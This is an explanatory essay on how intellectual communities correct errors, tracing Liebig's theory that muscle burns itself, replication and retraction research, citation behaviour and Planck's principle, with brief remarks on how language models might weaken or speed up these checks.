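# How intellectual communities correct their errors, and which checks AI-mediated discourse could bypass

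## What does it take for a community to correct an error?

An intellectual community, such as a science, a scholarly field or a philosophical tradition, corrects an error when it finds out that something it believed is mistaken and stops relying on it. Any regular process that brings this about is a correction mechanism. The best-known are repeating experiments, argument between opponents, the arrival of new members who never held the old belief, and the slow revision of what everyone reads. All of them developed among people who wrote, judged and read one another's work themselves. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of the writing, judging and reading, and it is an open question which mechanisms they weaken and which they speed up.

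### Error, opinion and fashion

An error here is a claim that a community relies on even though it is false or the reasons given for it do not support it. A community can drop such a claim without correcting it. Researchers may lose interest, funders may move on, or a word may go out of style. Nobody has then shown that the old view was wrong, and it may well come back. Opinion can also move from truth to error. A change counts as a correction only when people make it because of evidence or argument against the claim, of a kind its defenders could recognise as relevant.

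A word can become more popular after the theory behind it has been abandoned. The chemist Gerrit Mulder used "protein" for a single substance from which he thought all animal tissue was made. Chemists gave up that theory, yet *Primed for power*, Blaxter and Garnett's (2022) history of ideas about protein, describes how the word's frequency in books on nutrition began to climb around 1870 and rose steeply until 1900. The word no longer referred to Mulder's chemistry, but it still implied that protein was the primary substance of nutrition. Anyone who judged by frequency alone would have wrongly concluded that Mulder's theory had succeeded.

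### Detection, acceptance, propagation

A correction has three steps. Someone has to find the error (detection), the community has to agree that it is one (acceptance), and later work has to change accordingly (propagation). The correction lag is the time from when an error enters the literature until later work stops building on it.

Each step can fail on its own. An error can persist because nobody tests it, critics can be right and still be ignored, and dietary tables and cookery books can go on using a claim after specialists agree that it is wrong. All of this happened to a claim that the German chemist Justus Liebig made in 1842.

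### Liebig and the muscle that burns itself

Liebig held that muscles work by consuming their own substance. He thought that foods containing nitrogen, which we now call protein, rebuilt the muscle during rest, while starch, sugar and fat only kept the body warm. *Bodies, Sport and Science in the Nineteenth Century* (Heggie, 2016) gives several points in the idea's favour: athletes already favoured high-protein diets, strong people tended to have large muscles, and urea, a waste product of protein breakdown, turned up in the urine of people doing hard work. But the idea was untested. Liebig never carried out a physiological experiment, and according to Katch's *Justus von Liebig*, he so dominated chemistry that other scientists generally accepted his pronouncements without review until the 1850s.

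An argument against Liebig's theory appeared within three years, but it did not lead to a correction. In 1845 the physician Julius Robert Mayer calculated that if muscle were the fuel for its own work, a 150-pound man, who carries about 15 pounds of dry muscle, would burn all of it in eighty days. His heart would last eight days, and its ventricles two and a half. Mayer concluded that muscle is the engine and that the blood carries the fuel. In his June 1866 lecture *On the Source of Muscular Power*, the chemist Edward Frankland recalled that this view then "sank into oblivion" for two decades, while most textbooks treated Liebig's doctrine as almost self-evident.

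The physiologist Adolf Fick and the chemist Johannes Wislicenus carried out the experiment on 29 and 30 August 1865 by climbing the Faulhorn, a Swiss mountain that rises 1,956 metres above the Lake of Brienz. For thirty-one hours they ate no protein, only starch cakes fried in fat, with sugary tea, beer and wine to drink. They measured the nitrogen in their urine to work out how much muscle their bodies could have broken down. By their own rough calculations, that muscle could not have supplied enough energy for the climb, though the shortfall was modest. Heggie gives about 250 kilocalories available against 305 needed for Fick, and 249 against 352 for Wislicenus, with no allowance for digestion or detours.

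The sums were rough because nobody had measured how much energy muscle yields in the body. Frankland supplied the missing number. He burned dried beef muscle and urea in a calorimeter, a device that captures the heat of a reaction in water, and subtracted the energy that leaves the body unused in urea. He then compared supply with demand, in kilogram-metres (the work of raising one kilogram by one metre):

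| | Fick | Wislicenus |
|---|---|---|
| Most dry muscle the body could have used | 37.17 g | 37.00 g |
| Energy that muscle could supply | 68,690 | 68,376 |
| Work of the climb, with heartbeat and breathing | 159,637 | 184,287 |
| Energy needed if half of it turns into work | 319,274 | 368,574 |

The muscle burned during the climb could have supplied less than half of the work. Since even under favourable conditions a muscle turns only about half of its energy into motion, the true share was scarcely a fifth. The result was persuasive partly because everyone already agreed that muscular power comes from the reaction of food with oxygen, and Liebig's own theory made nitrogen the measure of muscle burned. But the result was narrower than later retellings suggest, because it ruled out protein only as the sole fuel. Jason Hu, a research-integrity director at the publisher Taylor & Francis, writes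 in the essay *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026) that the climb pointed to fats and carbohydrates as the fuel instead of protein.

The arithmetic took time to win acceptance. The prominent American physiologist Austin Flint Jr was still defending Liebig in 1877 and 1878, as Heggie recounts, using measurements on Edward Payson Weston, a champion long-distance walker. When Weston came to London in 1876, Flint's rival Frederick Pavy analysed his urine, including samples from a 48-hour, 180-mile walk, and concluded that protein alone could not have powered him. Flint did have some evidence for his view. Many experiments of the period found more nitrogen in the urine after exercise, according to *Effect of five hours of mixed exercise on urinary nitrogen excretion*, a 2024 study, but few used a standardised diet or a control trial, and they did not settle the question. The rise in nitrogen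 that Flint could point to was too small to account for the energy used.

Propagation took longest and was uneven. Edmund Parkes, a professor of military hygiene, confirmed the Faulhorn result on British soldiers in the 1860s, and the army revised its rations. Elsewhere, ideas derived from the theory outlasted it. Carl Voit, a physiologist who began in Liebig's research group, came to reject Liebig's view that starch and fat merely warm the body. Yet in 1876 he still maintained that a man doing moderate work needs 118 grams of protein a day, and institutions across Europe planned meals by his figures. Voit's American student Wilbur Atwater then studied university boat crews, reasoning that hard-working young men with money would tend to choose the best diet. He found that they ate 155 grams a day and took this as confirmation. But Blaxter and Garnett explain that the crews' coaches had been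 urging them to eat extra meat, in large part because of what German nutritionists taught. Atwater went on to recommend 125 grams in the US Department of Agriculture's first dietary advice, more than double the department's present figure. A review of Russell Chittenden's book, *Physiological Economy in Nutrition* (1905), still described Voit's numbers as the accepted standard, which Chittenden was only then challenging.

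The decisive test came 23 years after Liebig's claim, but a prominent defence appeared after 36 years, and the dietary standard was still in place after 63. Hu puts the whole correction at a century. The longer figures call for some caution. The inflated protein allowance descends from Liebig's error but is a separate claim, since a person can need plenty of protein without using it as fuel for physical work.

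### Why a group can correct what its members cannot

Liebig did not correct himself, and he defended the theory aggressively when others challenged him. Philosophers and sociologists have several explanations of how a community can correct errors better than its individual members do.

John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that because everyone is fallible, an opinion that society silences may be true. Even if it is mostly false, it may contain a part of the truth that the accepted view leaves out. And even if the accepted view is wholly true, people who never hear it contested will not properly understand it or the reasons for it. But Mayer was free to speak, and did, and nobody took up his point. Freedom of discussion alone does not remedy that.

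The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth in 1878 as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and thought that no individual could hope to reach it alone. Longino (2001) observes in *The Fate of Knowledge* that his writings leave it unclear whether agreement makes an opinion true or whether reality eventually forces agreement. A more practical difficulty for correcting errors is that the definition doesn't specify when the ultimate agreement will be reached. Physiologists agreed about muscle in 1850, for example, but could not tell from their agreement whether it was final.

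Karl Popper thought the function of criticism was to eliminate false theories, a harsher role than Mill had given it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) separates his logical idea that a theory with a false consequence is itself false from his practical idea that scientists try to expose the flaws in one another's theories. Longino objects that the logical idea is weaker than Popper needed, because a theory yields a prediction only with the help of background assumptions. A failed prediction therefore leaves open whether to give up the theory or one of the assumptions. A defender of Liebig could have suggested that the missing nitrogen was still inside the climbers when they reached the summit. Fick and Wislicenus anticipated this objection and included all the nitrogen they excreted in the six hours after the ascent. Answering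 an objection in advance like this requires knowing what an opponent is likely to say.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, looked to the norms of science as an institution. One is organized scepticism, which means suspending judgment and scrutinising beliefs with detachment, by empirical and logical criteria. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, stresses that Merton treats another norm, disinterestedness, as a feature of the institution, not a personal trait of scientists. On this view, Liebig's vanity did not matter as long as others scrutinised his work. But Gobatie (1985), in *Merton's normative structure and the contemporary scientific enterprise*, points out that Merton uses "norm" ambiguously, both for what scientists do and for what they ought to do. If a norm is only what scientists ought to do, it cannot explain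 why errors get caught, and chemists' lenient treatment of Liebig suggests that scrutiny can lapse when a scientist is famous.

Helen Longino gives the most specific account. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, she argues that a community needs four things for criticism to change minds: venues where criticism can appear, uptake (members respond to it and change), public standards to which critics can appeal, and "tempered equality of intellectual authority", which gives different voices a hearing while allowing for differences in expertise. In *The Third Way*, a largely admiring review of her book, Philip Kitcher (2002) objects that she only sketches the tempering and does not explain how to prevent the uninformed from voting on scientific questions, which he thinks would be a disaster. Longino herself points out that an assumption every member shares escapes criticism, and may even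 gain strength from having survived. Her remedy is to let outsiders in, though she concedes that the outsiders who could see the problem may live too far away or may not have been born yet.

### Four conditions

Taken with the Liebig case, these arguments suggest four conditions under which correction is likely.

The people judging a claim must make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses a certain flaw 40 per cent of the time. If their misses are unrelated, all three overlook it about 6 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they always miss the same things, the figure stays at 40 per cent, and the extra reviewers add only an impression of agreement. Kitcher gives an example from primatology. Until women entered the field in large numbers in the 1970s, studies of dominance concentrated on aggression between males. The women noticed that apparently subordinate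 males were fathering many offspring by befriending females.

Somebody must also want to find the error. Pavy liked to challenge eminent figures, and Weston's visit let him challenge both Liebig and a personal critic with one set of samples. Liebig had a commercial incentive not to look for the error, since his Extract of Meat went on sale in the year of the Faulhorn climb. Rivalry like Pavy's is useful because, as Hu remarks, everyone benefits from a corrected record but almost nobody is rewarded for correcting it.

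The criticism must then reach the people who can act on it, who differ at each step. Mayer had to reach physiologists, while later critics had to reach whoever planned prison meals. Parkes did well because he was already part of the army's medical establishment.

Finally, the community needs enough time, which depends on how fast errors arrive as well as how fast critics work. A field that needs two years to test a claim can handle a few doubtful claims a year, but not thousands.

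None of these is strictly necessary, since scientists sometimes retract their own mistakes unprompted. Replication projects and experiments on group reasoning have since measured parts of the correction process.

### Bypass

Most members of a community see only the result of a check, such as an accepted paper, a line in a textbook or an apparent consensus. Bypassing a check means reaching that result without the check having taken place. If a paper is marked as reviewed but nobody read it, someone has bypassed the referee, whereas a referee who reads it closely and misses the flaw has failed. Bypass is much older than computers, as Liebig's place in the textbooks shows, and it need not involve dishonesty. Hu illustrates it with an example from the later history of Liebig's meat extract. When the makers of OXO built a tower on the Thames in the 1920s, advertising along the river was forbidden.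 The designers shaped the windows as an O, an X and another O, which lit up the brand name on the riverfront without breaking the rules.

Language models make many such results easy to produce. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers run it over an enormous body of text, and at each point it assigns probabilities to the next word or fragment of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Repeated trillions of times, this builds up grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of reasoning ability. In further training, developers reward answers that people or automatic graders rate highly, and solutions that pass a test. The finished model writes one fragment at a time, each based on all the text before it. It drafts, reviews and summarizes papers by the same operation, starting from different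 text and often using search engines or other software. Training also passes on the errors in the text, and the basic procedure doesn't mark which claims someone has since refuted. A model trained only on the physiology books of 1860 would very probably have explained, fluently, that muscle burns itself, but a present-day model, given Mayer's figures and asked whether the theory could be right, can redo the arithmetic in seconds.

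## How well does published research correct itself?

Liebig's theory of muscle is only one case, and it was eventually corrected. Over the past fifteen years, researchers have looked for a more general answer by repeating large batches of studies and checking whether other scientists kept relying on those that failed to replicate. Most of this work concerns psychology and the other social and behavioural sciences, so its results may not apply to physics or history.

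The epidemiologist John Ioannidis had already given reasons to doubt that correction happens by default. According to Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, the outcome depends on whether anyone replicates a finding, that is, tests the same question with new data, and on how well they do it. There are six possibilities:

| | Replication gives the right answer | Replication gives the wrong answer | Nobody replicates |
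|---|---|---|---|
| Finding is true | Optimal | False nonreplication | Unconfirmed discovery |
| Finding is false | Self-correcting | Perpetuated fallacy | Unchallenged fallacy |

Only one of the six corrects an error. Ioannidis suggested that perpetuated and unchallenged fallacies may make up most of the evidence in circulation in several fields, including many areas of psychology. Whether he is right depends on how often people test findings and how often the tested findings hold up.

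### What happens when somebody checks

The broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began funding in 2019. Its main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from economics to criminology.

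Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report the replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Teams started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan before the work began. A typical replication had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported.

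Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1 per cent) replicated, meaning that the new result showed the same pattern and was statistically significant (chance alone would rarely produce it). When each paper counts equally, however many of its claims the teams tested, the figure is 49.3 per cent. In most of the failures the replicators found no significant effect, but for about a tenth of the papers they found a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in another, and for the median finding that share fell from about 6 per cent to about 1 per cent.

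The share of findings that replicated depends heavily on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. Under the strictest, the original estimate must lie within the replication's margin of error. A large replication has a narrow margin, so an exaggerated finding fails even if the effect is real. Under the most lenient, the combined result of the two studies must be significant, so the original evidence counts in its own favour. The median rate was 49.3 per cent, so "about half" is a fair summary, but a critic and a defender of a field could each choose a respectable criterion and disagree widely.

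A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was wrong. The replicators may have missed a real effect by chance, or changed a detail that mattered. Small effects are easy to miss even with large samples. The median replication had a sample of 545 people, and at that size a true correlation of 0.10 would reach significance only about two times in three.

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) adds that replications will succeed less often than planned even when the original estimates are unbiased, because overestimates lower the chance of success more than underestimates raise it. Suppose a team chooses its sample size to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size first estimated. If that estimate was a quarter too high, the real chance is about 74 per cent. If it was a quarter too low, the chance rises to about 99 per cent.

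Replicators also make mistakes. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* (2019) describes several from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, an earlier attempt to repeat 100 studies from 2008. In these cases the original authors found something wrong in the replicators' data and wrote a response. Most of the responses are posted online beside the replication reports, but nobody had changed the verdict from "failed" to "invalid" or "inconclusive". A successful replication can also mislead, because both studies may share the same flaw, such as the uncontrolled diets in many of the nineteenth-century nitrogen experiments.

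### How seldom anybody checks

Replications are rare outside such programmes, and *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* (2024) describes their prevalence in the behavioural sciences as very low. Even SCORE, with government money and hundreds of researchers, completed replications for only about one in nine of its eligible papers. Its results came out seven to seventeen years after the original papers, which gives some idea of how long correction takes, even before anyone reacts to the results.

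Reanalysing the original data costs much less, and researchers can now use AI to look for mistakes, but a full recheck requires the data. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 SCORE papers. Analysts tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately for 74 per cent. The rate was 91 per cent when they had the authors' data and code, but 38 per cent when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Some of those failures may reflect missing information rather than mistakes by the authors.

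Journals publish few corrections. *Correction notices in psychology* (2020) puts the rate at about one per hundred articles. Yet when another team rechecked 35 articles with open data in the journal *Cognition*, 24 contained at least one value the team could not reproduce. With help from the original authors, that number fell to 13.

Replication is expensive, so it would help to know which findings to check. SCORE tested whether people could predict which findings would replicate. In one method, participants traded assets whose value depended on the outcome of a replication, and the organisers read the market price as a forecast. In the other, groups discussed each claim before the organisers combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, but only 37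 replications were available to check them against. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, each method rated the first as more likely to replicate about 76 per cent of the time. When the forecasts were treated as yes-or-no predictions, the market was right for 73 per cent of claims and the groups for 68 per cent.

Machines did worse. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) built three AI systems, and *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that none of them could tell replicable claims from the rest. The systems came out of a programme that began in 2019, so they are a poor guide to what current language models can do. The Center for Open Science has since run a contest for newer automated methods. According to its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the third round used only 41 claims, too few for strong conclusions about how well calibrated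 the forecasts were. The teams had seen earlier outcomes and may also have expected a replication rate about ten percentage points above the real one.

Human forecasts are good enough to help decide which findings to test first, but they cannot replace the test. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, conclude that replicating a finding is much more informative than predicting whether it will replicate.

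Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020) make a reasonable case, in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, that a field should not try to check everything. Nearly 40 per cent of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, while only 1.3 per cent receive more than fifty, and an error that nobody builds on does little damage. They simulate a system in which scientists publish freely and concentrate replication on the findings that attract interest. This saves effort, but it works only if scientists stop relying on a popular finding once a replication has failed.

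### Errors that authors already know about

Authors may know about a problem long before anyone else, because only they know which analyses they tried and left out. The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to say publicly that they no longer believed one of their own findings, and to take responsibility for the mistakes behind it. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) contains thirteen such statements. Christopher Chabris, for example, reported in 1992 that chess masters recognise positions better with the right half of the brain. In his statement, he explains that he and his co-author tried several rules for discarding unusual trials and chose an uncommon one that suited their hypothesis. Seven of the thirteen statements describe some form of p-hacking, which means making choices during the analysis that favour a publishable result. Readers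 of the original papers could hardly have detected these choices.

In another case, openness led to a quick correction. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had shared the data and code behind a paper on hormones and make-up preferences. A colleague who wanted to use them in a workshop noticed a problem with the statistical model. Jones and DeBruine looked into it over a couple of days, found that their main result was no longer significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper.

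Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously and found that 44 per cent had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Only 17 per cent of those who described such a case said their loss of confidence was on the public record. Among those who had not disclosed it, 68 per cent were not sure enough of the problem, 46 per cent thought disclosure unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, and 33 per cent worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. About a quarter worried about how others would see it.

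The organisers recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, so the 44 per cent figure cannot be generalised to all scientists. People who have had doubts about their own work may have been keener to answer. Selection is less likely to explain the low rate of disclosure, because people who volunteer for a survey on self-correction are probably no more secretive than their colleagues. In the undisclosed cases, somebody has already found the error, or at least suspects it, but the community cannot accept a correction without hearing about it.

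### Do failed replications change what people cite?

A failed replication, by contrast, is usually public. If scientists take it seriously, they should cite the original finding less often, or cite it with a warning. Two studies that counted citations came to apparently different conclusions.

In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) tracked citations to 98 articles from 2008 that the Reproducibility Project had tried to replicate. The project published its results in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5 to 9 per cent compared with a successful one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication attempt.

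Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations to 228 papers before and after they failed to replicate, adjusting for how citations normally rise and fall as such papers age. After the failure, the papers received an average of 20.8 citations a year, 14 per cent fewer than the predicted 24.1, and the gap widened over time. The immediate drop disappeared in one of the alternative models, but the growing decline remained in all of them.

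Sample size could explain much of the disagreement. Clark and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 100 papers that failed to replicate to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the immediate drop. Von Hippel's 98 articles included some that replicated successfully, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

The length of follow-up matters because an average over the first few years will understate a decline that starts small and grows. Von Hippel's headline figure is an average, whereas Clark and colleagues estimated the change from year to year. They had 1,115 yearly counts from after the failures, or about five years per paper, which is not clearly longer than von Hippel could have had.

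The two studies also used different comparisons. Trust in psychology fell generally during the 2010s, which may by itself have led scientists to cite many older papers less. Such a trend can distort a comparison between a paper and its own past, but it largely cancels out when failed replications are compared with successful ones. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that changing methods and other criticism could have contributed to the fall they found. The true effect of a failed replication might therefore be somewhat below 14 per cent and still be compatible with von Hippel's results, and even a 14 per cent fall would leave about six in every seven citations.

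To find out what those continuing citations say, somebody has to read them. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, did so for four famous claims that had met with overwhelming contrary evidence:

| Claim | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Using willpower on one task leaves less for the next (ego depletion) | 67 people, effect 2.05 | 2,141 people, effect 0.04 |
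| Smiling makes things seem funnier (facial feedback) | 92 people, effect 0.82 | 2,124 people, effect 0.03 |
| Seeing money makes people more supportive of the social system (money priming) | 30 people, effect 0.80 | 6,333 people, effect 0.01 |
| Seeing the US flag moves Americans towards Republican views (flag priming) | 70 people, effect 0.50 | 4,896 people, effect 0.01 |

The facial-feedback effects are in points on a rating scale, and the others are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. In all four replications the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

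Citations to the facial-feedback study fell from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019, and the share that were favourable fell from 88 to 78 per cent. For the classic ego-depletion study, 79 per cent of citations were favourable before the replication and 77 per cent afterwards. Around four-fifths of the articles citing that study did not mention the replication. Articles in a small specialist literature cited it more often. The replicators had adapted their task from a more recent ego-depletion experiment, and more than 88 per cent of the articles citing that experiment also cited the replication.

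Hardwicke and colleagues could not tell whether authors who left out the replication had never heard of it or had chosen to ignore it. Not knowing would mean that news of the replication had failed to reach them, while leaving it out knowingly would mean that they had not accepted the result or did not want to argue about it. Sixty articles cited both studies and still favoured the original, and about half of these gave a reason. Most of the counterarguments, 45 out of 58, appealed to differences in method or to conditions under which the effect might still appear. Such objections are not necessarily stubborn, since the ego-depletion replicators had used a modified computer task instead of the classic procedure. Only a minority of the articles defending the original results came from the original authors or their past collaborators. Readers can assess the arguments in these articles, which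 they cannot do when an article never mentions the replication.

### Retracted papers

A retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, leaves less room for disagreement than a failed replication, and scientists generally respond to it more strongly. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2012 study in which Furman, Jensen and Murray compared retracted biomedical papers with the papers immediately before and after them in the same journals. Within a year, the retracted papers were receiving 45 per cent as many citations as their neighbours, and later 20 per cent. Furman and colleagues also read the remaining citations to 20 of the retracted papers and found that most either showed awareness of the retraction or did not build on the findings.

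Most of those retractions came within two years of publication, and later ones may have much less effect. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports on a 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd and three colleagues about 172 clinical-trial papers by a single nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 and attached warnings to another 79, on average five years after publication. Papers with and without notices reached their citation peak at about the same age, roughly four to five years, and their citations then declined at similar rates. By the time a typical notice appeared, other researchers had already made most of their citations to the paper. The information scientist Jodi Schneider doubts that results from one researcher's papers will generalize, though the trials appeared in 65 journals.

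One retracted trial shows how long an error can persist when the warning is hard to find. In 2005 the medical journal *Chest* published a trial in which a supplement rich in omega-3 fatty acids reduced inflammation in patients with chronic lung disease. The journal retracted it in 2008, after a university determined that an author had falsified data. Researchers cited the trial for at least eleven more years. Of 112 later citations whose text was available, 107 did not mention the retraction, and 44 of those described the trial in some detail. In the two years after the retraction, the trial received 14 citations in one major index, twice as many as in the two years before.

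Many of these authors probably didn't know the article had been retracted. In early 2020 none of its online copies carried a retraction mark, so even a careful author could have downloaded the article, read all of it and cited it in good faith. The missing mark also matters for language models trained on such copies. The retraction notice itself was hard to find. A search for the article's title on one major publisher's site returned the notice as result 82 of 194, and only one of eight databases reliably led readers from its record of the notice to the notice itself.

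Retractions seem to work better on prominent papers, though the evidence is mixed. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compares retracted papers with similar papers that were not retracted. The more citations a paper had before its retraction, the more it generally lost afterwards. But *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports that average citations rose after retraction for papers that had drawn heavy coverage in the news or on social media. Some of those citations came from editorials, which may well have been discussing what went wrong.

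### What citation counts miss

A citation count includes both editorials about a scandal and papers that rely on the discredited result. Authors cite work to attack it, to borrow a method or to show that a topic is popular. Clark and colleagues note that, in earlier studies, between 3 and 12 per cent of the citations after a failed replication were critical. A fall in the total therefore understates the fall in favourable citations. Counts can also exaggerate a change of mind, because authors stop citing papers when a topic goes out of fashion, whatever they believe about the findings.

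Scientists' private beliefs may differ from the published record. Hardwicke and colleagues mention an experiment in which research psychologists read the results of replications and then reported how much they still believed the original findings. They often changed their minds in the right direction, but only modestly. It is unclear whether they would do the same with a theory they had built a career on.

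A retracted study can influence publications that never cite it. An author may learn about the study from a review article and cite only the review. Among 152 publications that cited papers relying on the omega-3 trial, 23 appeared to repeat its claims secondhand, and 18 of those had drawn on the same review. One of the 23, an article from an Irish nutrition shop, told athletes that omega-3 fats might help them recover from illness and return to training sooner. Its source was a paper that had cited the falsified results.

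## Do fields change their minds only when their members change?

Many scientists keep citing a finding favourably after strong evidence against it has appeared. Perhaps people seldom give up what they learned early, and a field has to wait for new members. The physicist Max Planck came to believe this after failing to win over senior colleagues in an 1890s dispute about the theory of heat. In an autobiography written near the end of his life, he concluded that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that already knows it, rather than because it convinces those opponents.

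Planck's principle holds that fields correct themselves mainly by new members replacing old ones, rather than by existing members changing their minds. If this is right, correction is slow. Suppose careers last forty years, a field has equal numbers of people at every career stage, and every newcomer takes the new view while nobody else switches. After five years an eighth of the field holds the new view, after twenty years half of it does, and the last defender of the old view retires after forty.

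Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, quoted Planck in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. People in rival paradigms disagree partly about which problems matter and what would count as solving them, so no argument can force a defender of the old paradigm to switch. Kuhn compared the change to a conversion. He did not consider lifelong resistance unscientific, because confidence that the old paradigm will eventually solve its remaining puzzles also keeps scientists working on hard problems. But he was less pessimistic than Planck. He thought that most scientists eventually accept the new paradigm, a few at a time, and that only the last holdouts resist until they die.

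### Are older scientists harder to persuade?

If Planck was right, older scientists should be much slower to accept a new theory. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 with data on several dozen British scientists who lived through the debate over Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Those who rejected evolution were on average roughly ten years older than those who accepted it. But ages varied widely within both groups, so age accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance.

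Later tests also went against Planck's principle. Geoffrey Gorham wrote in 1991 about James Jeans, a physicist who resisted Planck's quantum theory and then converted to it. Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker revisited the statistical question in 1995. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) count these two publications and the earlier test as evidence that established scientists are not notably slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. The philosopher Brad Wray goes further and calls the principle "a myth" (quoted in Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities).

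Geology is an especially clear counterexample. Alfred Wegener argued early in the twentieth century that the continents had drifted apart, and most geologists outside the southern hemisphere treated the idea with contempt. They then embraced it "almost literally overnight" in the mid-1960s, according to *What kind of revolution occurred in geology*. Turnover could have replaced only about an eighth of them in five years, so most must have changed their minds. The sociologist Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists had adopted the new theory sooner than younger ones. Liebig's theory of muscle doesn't fit Planck's principle well either. Physiologists began to abandon it during Liebig's lifetime, and Flint was still defending it four years after Liebig's death.

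In all these cases, the new theory was broadly right. Someone who resists a new theory that turns out to be wrong has prevented an error, but historians have less reason to study the episode. The tests therefore measure how readily older scientists accept good new ideas, not how well they tell good ideas from bad ones.

### What happens when a star dies

Azoulay and colleagues suspected that Planck's effect was more likely to appear in ordinary research than in scientific revolutions. Once the evidence for a theory is overwhelming, scientists of any age have strong reasons to accept it. In ordinary research, many approaches compete without a clear winner, so one eminent person may have more influence over what everyone else works on. The team studied what happened in the academic life sciences when eminent researchers died early.

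The study began with 12,935 elite scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession in the United States. Each qualified through large grants, high citation counts, patents, membership of a national academy or early-career prizes. Of these scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age at death was 61, and 41 per cent of the deaths were sudden.

Azoulay and colleagues next defined each star's subfields. In the life sciences, the head of a laboratory is normally listed as the last author, so they took every paper on which the star was last author in the five years before death. For each paper, an algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine found the articles closest in topic, using words in titles and abstracts and keywords that professional indexers assign. The algorithm does not use citations or collaborations. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist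 who died in 2003, was last author on twelve papers in his final five years and so had twelve subfields. For his 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, the algorithm found 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 of these small subfields in all.

Subfields grow and fade even when no star dies, so simply counting articles before and after a death would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues therefore matched the dead stars' papers with papers by living stars. A matching paper had to come from the same journal and year, have similar numbers of authors and citations, and belong to a star whose age was within five years of the dead star's. One match for Herskowitz's paper was a study of the hepatitis C virus by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching produced 31,142 comparison subfields, whose output had followed a similar path to that of the dead stars' subfields until the deaths.

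The effect of a star's death is the change in output in the star's subfields relative to the change in the comparison subfields. If output fell by 10 per cent in the comparison subfields and by 2.3 per cent in the star's, the effect would be an increase of 8.6 per cent (0.977 ÷ 0.900 = 1.086). An increase can therefore be a slower decline, and raw average output did fall in both groups in the years after a death.

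Leaving out the star's own papers, the effects were:

| | Articles | Grants from the US National Institutes of Health |
|---|---|---|
| Former collaborators | −20.7% | −23.3% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| All authors | +5.2% | +4.7% |

The changes for all authors combined are too small to distinguish from zero. Former collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the articles, so a modest rise among everyone else could offset their steep decline. Both effects grew over time. The extra articles were also unusually influential. Non-collaborators' output of articles in the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, while their output in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

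Most of the subfield's growth after the star's death came from people who had published little or nothing there while the star was alive, rather than from the star's rivals. Azoulay and colleagues found this by calculating what share of each author's earlier publications belonged to the subfield. The newcomers worked on its central topics but drew on more recent research, much of it from outside the subfield.

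Most of these newcomers were established scientists moving in from other subfields, not the new generation Planck described. Most of the effect came from stars who died younger, while the deaths of stars who had reached an advanced age made little measurable difference. These results fit an explanation based on the stars' dominance better than one based on old people clinging to old ideas.

### Why outsiders stayed away

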